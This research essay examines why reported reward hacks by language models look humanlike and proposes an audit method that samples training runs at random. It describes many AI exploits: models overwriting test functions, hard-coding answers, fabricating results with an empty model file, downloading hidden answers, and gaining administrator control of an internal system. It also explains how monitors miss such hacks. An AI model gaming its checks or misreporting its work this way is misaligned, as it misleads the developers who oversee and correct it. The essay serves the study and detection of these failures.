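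Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited leaky verifiers, for example by using degenerate solutions or scoring that was too lenient towards approximate ones. Suppose the task is to fit 11 discs into the smallest possible square, and the scoring program ignores overlaps below 0.001 to allow for rounding errors. A search can then overlap neighbouring discs by just under 0.001 and report a smaller square than is possible without overlap.

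Stricter scoring would remove that advantage, so this is an exploit by effect. It doesn't closely resemble exam cheating either, although one could compare it to a builder who uses up every permitted tolerance. Mathematicians are well placed to catch such tricks because they can compare a result with the best known one and recheck the object with exact arithmetic. Ordinary training runs have few comparable checks, especially when the task is to write a helpful or playful answer.

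### Would a large exploit make the score jump?

Developers investigate sudden jumps in reward, so they will probably find large exploits even when they have no name for the trick. METR's staff found hacks on RE-Bench by inspecting suspiciously high scores. A careful developer can also stop a training run, list the tasks the model has suddenly begun to solve, and read those attempts. If they reveal a loophole, the developer can close it and restart from an earlier version of the model.

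This works less well when the gain is gradual. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up through "a spiking training metric", and says the habit "crept in subtly". Suppose an exploit adds 5 points to the average score over 5,000 training steps, or 0.001 points per step. If each step uses 500 attempts and about half of them pass, chance alone typically moves the average by about 2 points at each step. The 5 points do add up over the whole run, but they are mixed with the effects of everything else the model has learned in that time.

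Scores near the maximum can't rise sharply either. An agent that already passes 97% of its visible tests can gain at most 3 percentage points by replacing honest code with an exploit.

Even a visible gain helps expose a hack only if the person or program investigating it can recognise what happened. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues include in an appendix an earlier study that tested an automatic version of this check. Agents spent 100 steps improving code for graphics processors or solving optimisation problems. In one condition, the model reviewed its previous attempts for signs of hacking after every new best score. The share of runs that improved the visible score without improving the real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1% for the processor code but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% for the optimisation problems.

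These results don't measure how well developers would do, because the model was reviewing its own work. The study also covered only ten optimisation problems, and its figures include honest overfitting. But the results show that a review after each improvement doesn't reliably reduce false gains. The same study found that false gains built up over time. On the processor code, the difference between the rates of visible and real success grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100.

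In several known cases, people noticed something other than the score. OpenAI's employees kept reporting goblins, which were funny at first. One-word answers look wrong to anyone who reads the log. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control, and that the company didn't know until the system crashed.

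We know about these cases because somebody noticed them, so we can't infer from them how many exploits had no such side effect. If the Nerdy reward had favoured semicolons instead of goblins, the habit could have spread through the same models in the same way, and employees probably wouldn't have thought it worth reporting.

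## Whether the humanlike look comes from the models themselves

The opposing explanation is that language models do cheat mostly as people do, and the catalogues accurately reflect this. Reinforcement learning can make an exploit common only after the model has tried it. What a model tries depends on the text it learned from. People wrote most of that text, and it includes many accounts of copied homework, faked results and programmers who add a special case for a failing test. The first exploits a model tries should therefore be ones that people already know, and training will reinforce those.

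This argument supplies a mechanism for the humanlike look. It also explains the contrast with classical reinforcement learning, since the robot that slid along with its legs hooked together was not trained on human writing. If every step of the argument holds, a complete list of exploits would look much like today's catalogues.

### What training can reinforce

Work on mathematics problems supports the claim that training reinforces only what a model already tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model solved all 29 before this training when given 64 tries at each. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar result for a larger model. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single try by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems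 it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Training has nothing to reinforce on a problem that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about standard training, but argues that a curriculum can supply the missing structure and raise the limit on what the model can learn.

Exploits seem to follow the same rule. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which naturally occurring flaws in a judge model a language model would learn to exploit. For each kind of hacking pattern, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly accepted it and how often the language model produced it before training. Only 19 of 174,760 responses at that stage fit any of 14 pattern families. The researchers' advance predictions named the winning pattern in three of four runs where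 a rule blocked one pattern, while predictions based on the judge's errors alone got none right. There were only four runs, and the predictions could only name patterns on the researchers' list, but the result suggests that a model's starting habits help determine which loophole it finds.

However, a model that "already tries" to exploit a loophole can do so very rarely. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let a solution replace `run_tests()`, the function that checked it. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of attempts. In every run, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models exploited it 79% of the time.

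If a model uses some exploit with probability p in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each training step in that study used 256 attempts, so we can compare its exploit with a much rarer one:

| Chance per attempt | One step (256 attempts) | 80 steps (20,480 attempts) | 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 21% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
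| One in a million | 0.03% | 2% | over 99.9% |

Training can also strongly reinforce rare successes. That study used GRPO, a method that compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It typically subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A passing attempt gets a weight of 1 if 8 of 16 attempts pass, but about 3.9 if it is the only one that passes. A strange exploit that works on a problem the model can't otherwise solve may therefore need to appear by chance only a few times before it becomes common.

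The claim about training is roughly right, but while training favors familiar exploits early on, unfamiliar ones can still appear in a long run.

### How long the head start lasts

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts away from its starting point. Let β be the weight of that penalty, and let A and B be two exploits with average rewards r_A and r_B. If P₀ is the probability of an exploit before training and P its probability at the ideal end point of training, then

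P(A) / P(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B) × exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

Suppose the model starts by using a familiar exploit once in 1,000 attempts and an unfamiliar one once in a million. If both earn the same reward, the familiar one stays 1,000 times as common however long training lasts. If the unfamiliar one earns 0.1 more and β is 0.1, the familiar one is still about 370 times as common. If β is 0.01 instead, the unfamiliar one becomes about 22 times as common as the familiar one.

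Verifiers that only pass or fail an attempt give the same reward to every exploit that reliably works, which is the condition most favorable to the human-text explanation. With open-ended scores, a slightly higher score can outweigh a much higher starting probability. Real training stops short of the ideal end point and may never sample the rarer exploit, so the formula describes only a tendency.

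Something like this happened when developers trained chatbots against reward models, networks that learn to predict human ratings. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, write that the chatbots often got high scores for incoherent or otherwise undesirable text. The chatbots had also learned from human text, but writing incoherently is not a known way for people to get better marks. Automatic verifiers have since become a standard part of training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) dates the change to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025.

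Strange loopholes still exist. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites work in which structured gibberish won high scores from automatic evaluations, and other work in which empty or malformed characters exposed weaknesses in verifier models. But it concludes from earlier studies that reward hacking mostly stays within meaningful text. Selective noticing can't easily explain this. Gibberish is an unfamiliar form of cheating, but anyone who read it would notice something was wrong, so reviewers should have reported it if it were common. Its rarity suggests that training on human text, helped by drift penalties, keeps exploits within a humanlike range. That range includes some odd behaviour, such as the model that answered only "Solution" and the ones that kept mentioning goblins.

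### Whether the attempts come from human text

The most direct evidence that training on text about cheating leads models to cheat comes from Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training several models on synthetic documents that contained no demonstrations of reward hacking. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. In the largest model of the series, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate model, training on the first set raised the rate of attempts to overwrite a test function from 0.02% to 0.09%.

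These effects may be much smaller in ordinary training. Each set contained roughly 100 million tokens or more on a single subject, two of the models didn't respond as expected to one of the sets, and realistic further training removed the increase in test overwriting. Hu and colleagues also measured how often the models hacked, but not whether the documents changed which hacks the models chose.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that documents can speed up learning too. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then on programming problems with faulty tests. In nearly every run, the model learned to hack within 10 to 15 steps, faster and more reliably than without the documents. But the instructions already mentioned the two available hacks, which were to end the program before the tests ran and to hard-code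 the answers. Jose and Stastny took this set-up from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who also gave models hints about the hacks. Such experiments can show what models do after learning to hack, but not which hacks they would have found by themselves.

Human text may also give models the general idea of cheating. A model rewarded for one trick might then become more likely to use others described in that text. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for this. After reinforcement learning on an arithmetic coding game with a known loophole, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate on separate programming problems was 38%, compared with 3% for the original model. The model hacked in different ways in the two settings, so it hadn't merely memorised one trick.

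EleutherAI's experiments are harder to reconcile with the argument. The team trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on its coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In one run, the score difference it used to measure hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The team tried many variations, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks.

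EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Both models had learned from large amounts of human text, which may have taught them how to cheat, but something else seems to determine whether they try without being told to.

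A habit that looks like part of a model's starting point may come from rewards in earlier reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* points out that most major model families now include reinforcement learning in their standard training, so its experiments use models from late 2024. The same problem affects results from newer models, including the Qwen 3 models in *Steering RL Training* and EleutherAI's study.

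The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining data. V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, exploited 0.6% of tasks. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. V3 most often took answers from files left near the task, while R1-Zero most often skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. This suggests that reinforcement learning can change the mix of exploits as well as their number, although V3 hacked too rarely for its mix to be strong evidence.

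In the same benchmark, 72% of exploit episodes from models that show their reasoning included an explicit rationale. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. Instead, it made up the results and submitted an empty model file. It described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints", an explanation similar to ones many students have probably given.

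The benchmark's fixed rules classify runs from the record of commands and files, so the 72% isn't simply a result of monitors catching the exploits that models explain. However, the rules cover only six preset categories. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but with so small a sample, the true share of unflagged runs containing exploits could still be almost 6%, close to the benchmark's average exploit rate of 6.5%. A model trained on human text will also tend to give ordinary human reasons for whatever it does, so a stated rationale isn't strong evidence that the exploit itself is familiar.

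The text that models learn from also describes exploits that no student would use. Video-game players publish detailed guides to walking through walls, and researchers publish lists of what their agents did. One of Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents opens with the boat that went round in circles. Real articles describe it too, so current models have presumably read about it. Learning from human text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's exploits will look like exam cheating. But biased catalogues could be partly self-fulfilling, because models that read mostly about familiar exploits may become more likely to use them.

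### Exploits that researchers chose in advance

Most of these experiments had little chance of finding an unfamiliar exploit. Hu and colleagues showed models a test function that could be overwritten, with comments pointing out the weakness. EleutherAI put hints about its exploits in the problem descriptions. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games" with loopholes the researchers had added, such as a score field the model could edit. In two of the games, models found the exploit by chance, received a reward and then used the exploit more and more often.

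The models in *Steering RL Training* exploited their one loophole in several inventive ways. Some replaced the test function with one that did nothing, some tested only a few answers they had hard-coded, and some printed the test values without checking them. But the study counted a solution as a hack only if it redefined the test function, so every hack it could record resembled a person rewriting their own exam.

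Planted loopholes can show how readily a model uses a known exploit, but not what share of its exploits would be familiar if it could choose from all those a real environment allows. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* don't plant exploits, but both sort what they find into patterns that people had already described.

### How the classical examples were chosen

The classical examples have a selection problem too, and it probably works in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes about digital evolution by sending a request to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Most of these stories had spread by word of mouth, and people told them partly for laughs. When evolution merely exploited a bug, researchers usually fixed the bug and moved on.

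A collection made this way is more likely to include a creature that somersaults instead of jumping than one that found a dull gap in a test. The list that Krakovna and colleagues drew on, which had grown to around 60 examples by 2020, isn't a random sample of classical exploits either.

GenProg, which repairs software by random changes and selection, is one of the few cases where anecdotes can be compared with a systematic check. Lehman and colleagues report that when GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list is never out of order. In another project, which limited programs' processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

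Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches GenProg's developers had reported for a set of 105 software defects. Only two of the defects had a correct patch. For 37 of the 55 defects GenProg had reportedly fixed, no patch gave the right outputs even on the test inputs. Some of the tests checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches that did give the right outputs on the test inputs, 104 only removed functionality, by deleting code or by inserting a command to return or exit early.

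Deleting code is occasionally the right repair, so not all 104 patches are exploits. But most of what GenProg produced was far duller than the anecdotes, and easier to recognise. People who mark programming homework have probably seen students delete the code that crashes. An early exit that satisfies a weak test also resembles the `exit(0)` trick that Baker and colleagues found in a language model. GenProg rearranges code that people wrote, but it was never trained on text about cheating.

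This suggests that the humanlike look depends partly on the environment. A simulated body can exploit errors in the physics, while a coding agent can exploit tests, answer files and timers. People designed those tests and answer files to work like an exam, so many ways of getting round them will look like exam cheating regardless of who or what finds them. Comparing robots in simulators with language models in code changes both the agent and the environment.

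### The same gridworld with and without human text

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small environments in which an agent moves one cell at a time around a grid. One is a simplified version of the boat race. The agent is supposed to travel clockwise round a track. It gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in that direction and loses 1 point for every step. If it keeps stepping onto an arrow tile and back, it gains 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, or 25 points in a 50-step episode. Travelling round the track as intended earns the same score, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

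Leike and colleagues trained two classical systems, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to move back and forth instead of completing the race. Çağatan and Zhao later converted the environments into text and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before this training, the models scored close to the minimum on both the visible reward and the hidden measure of real progress. Afterwards, they used the same back-and-forth exploit. The two larger models reached a visible reward of about 22, close to the calculated 25, but scored near 0 on real progress.

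GPT-5-mini ended up using the exploit without any training on the game. After step 36 of one episode, it moved between two cells until the end, even though its reasoning included the observation that it had been going back and forth.

Another environment rewards the agent for the number of tomato plants that appear watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, every plant appears watered. A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket. GPT-5-mini had a visible score of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41, which fits the same exploit.

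In these cases, training on human text made little difference to the form of the exploit, though it could make an agent more honest. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps of the track without being told that the game was a race, and its true score was 48.42, compared with −9.06 for a related model without extended reasoning. Training on human text also affected how the agents searched. The classical agents explored through random moves and needed careful tuning, while the language models went straight for the nearest reward and stopped looking for anything better.

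Training on human text didn't always make the models behave like humans. On a small island where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into the water, some of the trained language models headed straight for the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, and drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering for the whole episode. The visible and true scores are the same in that environment, so this wasn't an exploit, but it would fit easily into a collection of classical reward hacking anecdotes.

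The gridworlds are a fair but very limited comparison. An agent has only four moves, and people designed each environment around a known problem, so humanlike and strange exploits can hardly differ. A stronger test would be to run a language model and a search program like GenProg on the same coding tasks, with the same verifier, and sort their exploits by the same rules.

### What each explanation predicts

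The evidence points to three possible sources of the humanlike look: what models learn from human text, what reviewers notice, and what environments offer. Each makes different predictions if it is the main cause:

| Test | Human text shapes the exploits | Reviewers notice familiar exploits | Environments offer exam-like loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit that doesn't rely on recognising exploits | Familiar share about as high as in catalogues | Familiar share clearly lower than in catalogues | Familiar share about as high as in catalogues |
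| Longer or stronger optimization | Familiar share falls if strange exploits earn more, but holds if all earn the same | Catalogues stay humanlike even if the true share falls | Little change until developers close the familiar loopholes |
| Agent without pretraining in the same environment | Fewer familiar exploits than a language model | Both agents look humanlike in catalogues, but less so in an audit | Much the same exploits as a language model |

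A random audit can separate the effect of noticing from the effects of the model and the environment. It can't show whether a high share of familiar hacks comes from the model or from the environment, which is why the comparison with an untaught agent matters. GenProg and the gridworlds are some evidence that the environment plays a role, but they don't show how large that role is in the training of current models.

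All three explanations can be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent without pretraining produces one familiar exploit for every unfamiliar one in some coding environment. An audit of a language model in that environment finds four familiar exploits for every unfamiliar one, and a catalogue made from the same runs lists 19. Human text would then have multiplied the odds that an exploit looks familiar by 4, and selective noticing would have multiplied them by another 4.75. A reader of the catalogue would be right that the model cheats in a humanlike way, but would think 5% of its exploits were unfamiliar when the true share was 20%.

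## How to audit a random sample of training runs for exploits

A random audit estimates the familiar share for a whole set of trajectories, including those nobody noticed. Nobody seems to have published a full audit of this kind, but researchers have tried most of the parts, and a developer with access to its own training records could combine them.

### Choosing what to count

The auditor first has to write down which model, environments, training steps and range of scores the audit covers. For example, it could cover every trajectory that earned a reward of 1 in the coding environments between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a training run. The auditor should count trajectories, so a trick that the model used 500 times counts 500 times.

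A small change in the population sampled can greatly alter the measured rate of exploits. Jiang and colleagues mostly used prompts that encouraged shortcuts, and about 20% of the attempts in their dataset contain one. With a neutral prompt and tests that the agent couldn't edit, the figure was 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had people judge 456 trajectories drawn from more than 31,000 public agent runs, and 69% of the 456 contained reward hacking. That set includes deliberately elicited exploits, so 69% isn't an estimate for ordinary runs.

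Auditing only high-scoring runs makes sense if the concern is what training reinforces. It leaves out failed attempts at exploits and, where scores are open-ended, exploits that turn a poor result into a mediocre one.

The auditor also has to define an exploit by its effect on the score, using the repair test described earlier. The auditor should settle both this definition and the population before anyone reads the sample, because it is otherwise easy to narrow the definition when a strange case turns up. Kezendirane registered the plans for all five studies before collecting their data.

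The sample must be random and include trajectories that the monitor didn't flag. In Jiang and colleagues' dataset, for example, 104 of 1,000 randomly sampled attempts that the judge model had at first skipped contained shortcuts. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution, and a filter for very short solutions had removed these attempts. The researchers then had the judge read all 4,292 attempts of that type, and 95.5% were shortcuts. The rest of the sample had 5 shortcuts in 901 attempts, which suggests that about 200 remain among the 36,661 attempts that the judge never read.

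Random sampling removes bias in choosing which runs to read, but a reader can still miss unfamiliar kinds of exploit. Although the random sample exposed a gap that nobody had planned for, the judge sorts attempts into eight fixed categories and found only known types.

### Scoring the sample again

The auditor needs to rescore each sampled trajectory with a stronger check than the training verifier. For the median task, testing on held-out lists would expose the hard-coded function, and a formal proof could show that a function is correct for every possible list. For agents that change files or records, the auditor can replay the episode with the suspect action undone. Tasks without a clear right answer need an expert's judgment. METR, for example, had to ask a contest's maintainer which speed gains were legitimate.

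Even a perfect check of the final answer can miss an exploit. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to match telecom records belonging to the same entity. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests, and further tests wouldn't have helped because the answers were correct. In another run, an agent earned the same reward by working from the intended data.

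Telling these two runs apart requires a record of what the agent downloaded. Zheng and colleagues built a system, outside the agent's control, that logs such events, including what enters the scoring program and where the reward comes from. It classified runs with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript. Its rules were derived from known failures but concern boundaries, such as whether something the agent wrote can alter the scoring. The system can therefore catch an exploit that crosses a boundary even if nobody has named that kind of exploit. Catching one that stays within every boundary and takes advantage of a weak test still requires a reader who understands the task.

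The auditor then has to explain each remaining score gap. Many will come from honest errors, as SpecBench's large programs showed. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses two tests to check whether a loophole caused the score. If the correct answer may have leaked into a question, the researchers replace the leaked answer with a wrong one and check whether the model now fails, which they consider stricter than removing the leak. If the verifier may have a loophole, they score the same response with a verifier that lacks it. Both tests start from a suspected loophole, so an auditor who has none in mind must try undoing the model's actions one at a time.

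Some gaps will remain unexplained, and the auditor should report them separately. Counting them as honest errors would reintroduce recognizability bias, since unfamiliar exploits are likely to be among them.

### Rating familiarity

Raters now decide whether each confirmed exploit matches an entry on a fixed list of human ways to cheat. They shouldn't know whether the monitor flagged the case, because a rater who knows that the monitor missed an exploit may be quicker to call it strange. The wording of the description can also change the verdict, as GPT-5.1's trick with the browser showed. For at least some cases, two people should write descriptions independently so that the auditor can see how often this happens.

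The auditor should report how well the raters agree, and a plain percentage can mislead. If 90% of exploits are familiar, two raters who guess at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Raters who agree on 93% of these exploits have a kappa of only (0.93 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.61.

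*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.85 between two people who labelled 120 items each. The questions were narrow, such as whether a response agreed with a user's delusion. The person who checked Jiang and colleagues' labels agreed with 97% of them on whether an attempt was a shortcut, but with only 78.5% on the exact category. Familiarity is vaguer than the questions in either study, so raters will probably agree on it less often.

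### A worked example

In an example population of 100,000 high-scoring trajectories, a monitor flagged 2,000. The auditor examines 500 of the flagged trajectories and 1,000 of the others. Each flagged trajectory in the sample represents 2,000/500 = 4 trajectories, and each unflagged one represents 98,000/1,000 = 98. These numbers are called inverse-probability weights because each is 1 divided by a trajectory's chance of being sampled.

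| | Population | Sample | Weight | Familiar exploits found | Unfamiliar exploits found | Estimated familiar | Estimated unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 380 | 20 | 1,520 | 80 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 3 | 7 | 294 | 686 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,500 | | 383 | 27 | 1,814 | 766 |

Unfamiliar exploits make up 766 of an estimated 2,580 exploits, or 30%. Among the flagged trajectories they make up only 5%, so a catalogue based on the monitor would give that figure. Omitting the weights would give a figure hardly more accurate, 7% (27 of the 410 exploits in the sample).

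By the same totals, the monitor caught 1,520 of 1,814 familiar exploits (84%) and 80 of 766 unfamiliar ones (10%), so its recall ratio was about 8.

The 30% estimate depends almost entirely on seven trajectories. With 7 cases in a sample of 1,000, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.34% to 1.44%, or roughly 330 to 1,410 of the unflagged trajectories. If everything else in the table were exact, the unfamiliar share could be anywhere from 18% to 45%. That whole range is far above 5%, so even this small audit would show that the catalogue is misleading.

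Individual judgements also affect the estimate considerably. If the raters moved one of the seven to the familiar group, the unfamiliar share would fall from 30% to 26%. Another ten unflagged trajectories with unexplained gaps would represent 980 trajectories, and if all ten were unfamiliar exploits, the share would be 49%. Several people should therefore examine every unflagged case, even if one reader is enough for most of the flagged ones.

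To halve the width of the interval, the auditor has to read about four times as many unflagged trajectories. The table assumes that the rate stays at 7 in 1,000 and that one trajectory takes half an hour to re-score, read and rate:

| Unflagged trajectories examined | Unfamiliar exploits expected | 95% interval for the unflagged total | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 330 to 1,410 | 500 hours |
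| 4,000 | 28 | 475 to 990 | 2,000 hours |
| 16,000 | 112 | 570 to 825 | 8,000 hours |

Five hundred hours is about three months of work for one person, which a large developer can easily afford. Eight thousand is four years.

### Planting exploits to measure recall

The weights correct for trajectories that nobody examined, but not for exploits that readers missed in the trajectories they did examine. To measure how often readers miss exploits, somebody has to plant both recognizable and hard-to-recognize ones in the sample without telling them. Each planted exploit should pass the same test of effect as a real one, and the auditor leaves all planted exploits out of the final totals.

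Suppose the readers catch 27 of 30 planted familiar exploits and 12 of 30 unfamiliar ones. Dividing each estimate by the recall for that kind of exploit gives 1,814/0.9 = 2,016 familiar exploits and 766/0.4 = 1,915 unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar share rises from 30% to 49%. But 30 planted exploits of each kind are too few for a precise correction. The true recall on unfamiliar exploits could be between 25% and 58%, which would put the number of unfamiliar exploits between about 1,330 and 3,110, before counting the sampling error.

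Reading transcripts for hacks can be difficult. Those in Li and colleagues' HackBench have a median length of more than a million characters and 264 commands, and typically one of those commands is a hack. The best monitor they tested, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Most of these hacks were planted from a fixed list, so the 73% measures recall on known types.

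Inserting a hack into a finished transcript can leave traces that a real one wouldn't have. The alternative is to plant a loophole and let the agent exploit it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this by adding a simulated file system to text-based games. They planted four kinds of loophole:

- a hidden file containing the solution
- a bug in the game's source code, which the agent could read
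- a file containing the opponent's instructions
- a file through which the agent could insert text into what the opponent saw

A program flags each use of a loophole, so the labels don't depend on a reader's judgment. On average, the 12 models inserted text in 3.8% of trajectories and exploited the bug in 34.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of its trajectories, so the mix of exploits depends heavily on which loopholes the designer offers.

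An auditor could give such trajectories to the readers without the labels and count how many exploits they catch. But the method relies on known categories, so if a model won through a flaw that nobody had planted, Roth and colleagues would record a "hack-free" win. Their program also flags a model whenever it reads the solution file, even if that didn't help, so the auditor would have to check separately whether it changed the score.

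Unfamiliar exploits are harder to plant because somebody has to think of them first. Kezendirane's added orders are one attempt at an unfamiliar exploit, though arguably not a very strange one. A developer could also run a search program like GenProg in the same environment and plant whatever odd, high-scoring behaviour it finds, since those exploits would at least not come from a person's list.

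### Finding likelier trajectories

A tool that selects trajectories more likely to contain exploits can reduce the number an auditor has to read. For example, it might select 5,000 of the 98,000 unflagged trajectories, including 600 of the 686 unfamiliar exploits. If the auditor reads 500 of those 5,000 and 500 of the remaining 93,000, the standard error of the estimated number of exploits is about 145, compared with about 260 if the auditor reads 1,000 unflagged trajectories at random. Random sampling would need about three times as many trajectories to match that precision.

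Even if the tool selects mostly familiar exploits, the estimate will be correct on average, though less precise, as long as the auditor also samples the trajectories the tool didn't select and weights them properly. In this example, the auditor samples 500 of those trajectories, so each exploit found among them counts as 186. Skipping them to save time would give the audit the same bias as a catalogue, toward exploits that are easy to recognize.

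*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of trajectories. A language model summarises each action an agent takes without project-specific details, giving summaries such as "search for a class definition". The program places similar summaries near one another on a map and highlights regions where one group has many more actions than the others. A person then reads a few actions from each highlighted region.

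On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the map showed an unusual cluster of commands by the model MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was copying the original code from the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers closed this previously unreported loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three test cases, a reviewer using the tool would reach the first confirmed exploit 6 to 23 times sooner than by reading actions at random.

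The tool can find a cluster without a list of exploits, but a person still has to recognise what the cluster means. When Zhong and colleagues showed a similar history command to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step" until they told it about the problem. The exploits behind the 6-to-23-fold figure were also all familiar, mainly copying and editing tests. A trick that every group uses equally often won't stand out, and neither will one that appears in only a few runs.

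Adding newly found exploits to a monitor's instructions may not help either. Zhong and colleagues gave several monitors six examples they had found with the tool. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44% of hacks, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on particular patterns. An auditor who updates the monitor this way should measure its recall again.

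Another tool measures how much reasoning an answer needed. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* cuts a model's chain of thought off at various points, forces an answer each time and records the average reward. Suppose a model gets average rewards of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning, for a mean of 0.3. A model that copied a leaked answer might get 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 at the same points, for a mean of 0.94, because it had the answer almost from the start.

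Forcing models to answer before they finished reasoning caught an exploit that no teacher would recognise. Researchers trained the models on mathematics problems with a verifier that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The models learned to reason as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. Monitors that read the reasoning did poorly because it looked normal, but the forced early answers were already negative, so they earned the reward.

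In another experiment, about a quarter of the problems contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The researchers sorted the responses into two clusters by the effort measure and showed both to a language model, which identified the leak. Clusters based on a monitor's verdicts didn't reveal it.

The effort measure needs no categories, but it relies on the exploit being easier than the task. It will miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as an honest solution, and it can't be used on a model that writes no reasoning. The researchers take their threshold from the model before training, which they assume doesn't hack. An exploit that was common from the start would raise the threshold and become harder to detect.

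### Searching for loopholes in words and activations

Some methods search for loopholes without sampling trajectories. Biddulph and Carroll improve a model's instructions without changing its parameters. One language model attempts the tasks. Another reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. The program keeps revisions that raise the score. If the best way to score is an exploit, the final instructions will usually describe it in plain words.

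In one game, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader read these criticisms along with the answer. The optimised instructions told the model not to criticise its links, because criticism made the grader more likely to reject them. Among models that hacked often, a judge found that optimised instructions stated the exploit more consistently than the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning did.

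The search doesn't require a list of exploits, but it can find only exploits that a language model can put into words. The models rewriting the instructions also seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, so in most runs Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for them, which may favour tricks that already have names. In two of the three environments, no set of instructions produced rewards as high as reinforcement learning did. The final instructions may also omit a trick that the model already uses. In an earlier version of the word game, for example, the model hardly ever criticised itself whatever its instructions were, so the optimised instructions didn't have to mention this.

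In a version that takes less work, the auditor tells the model being trained to report each exploit it uses and to rate, say from 1 to 10, how far its approach departs from the intended one. This could work for tricks that the model has to reason out, but probably not for habits such as flattery. It also changes the population of runs being sampled, because a model told to look for exploits will behave differently from one that isn't. Either search can give the auditor loopholes to test for across all 100,000 trajectories, but not an estimate of how common they are.

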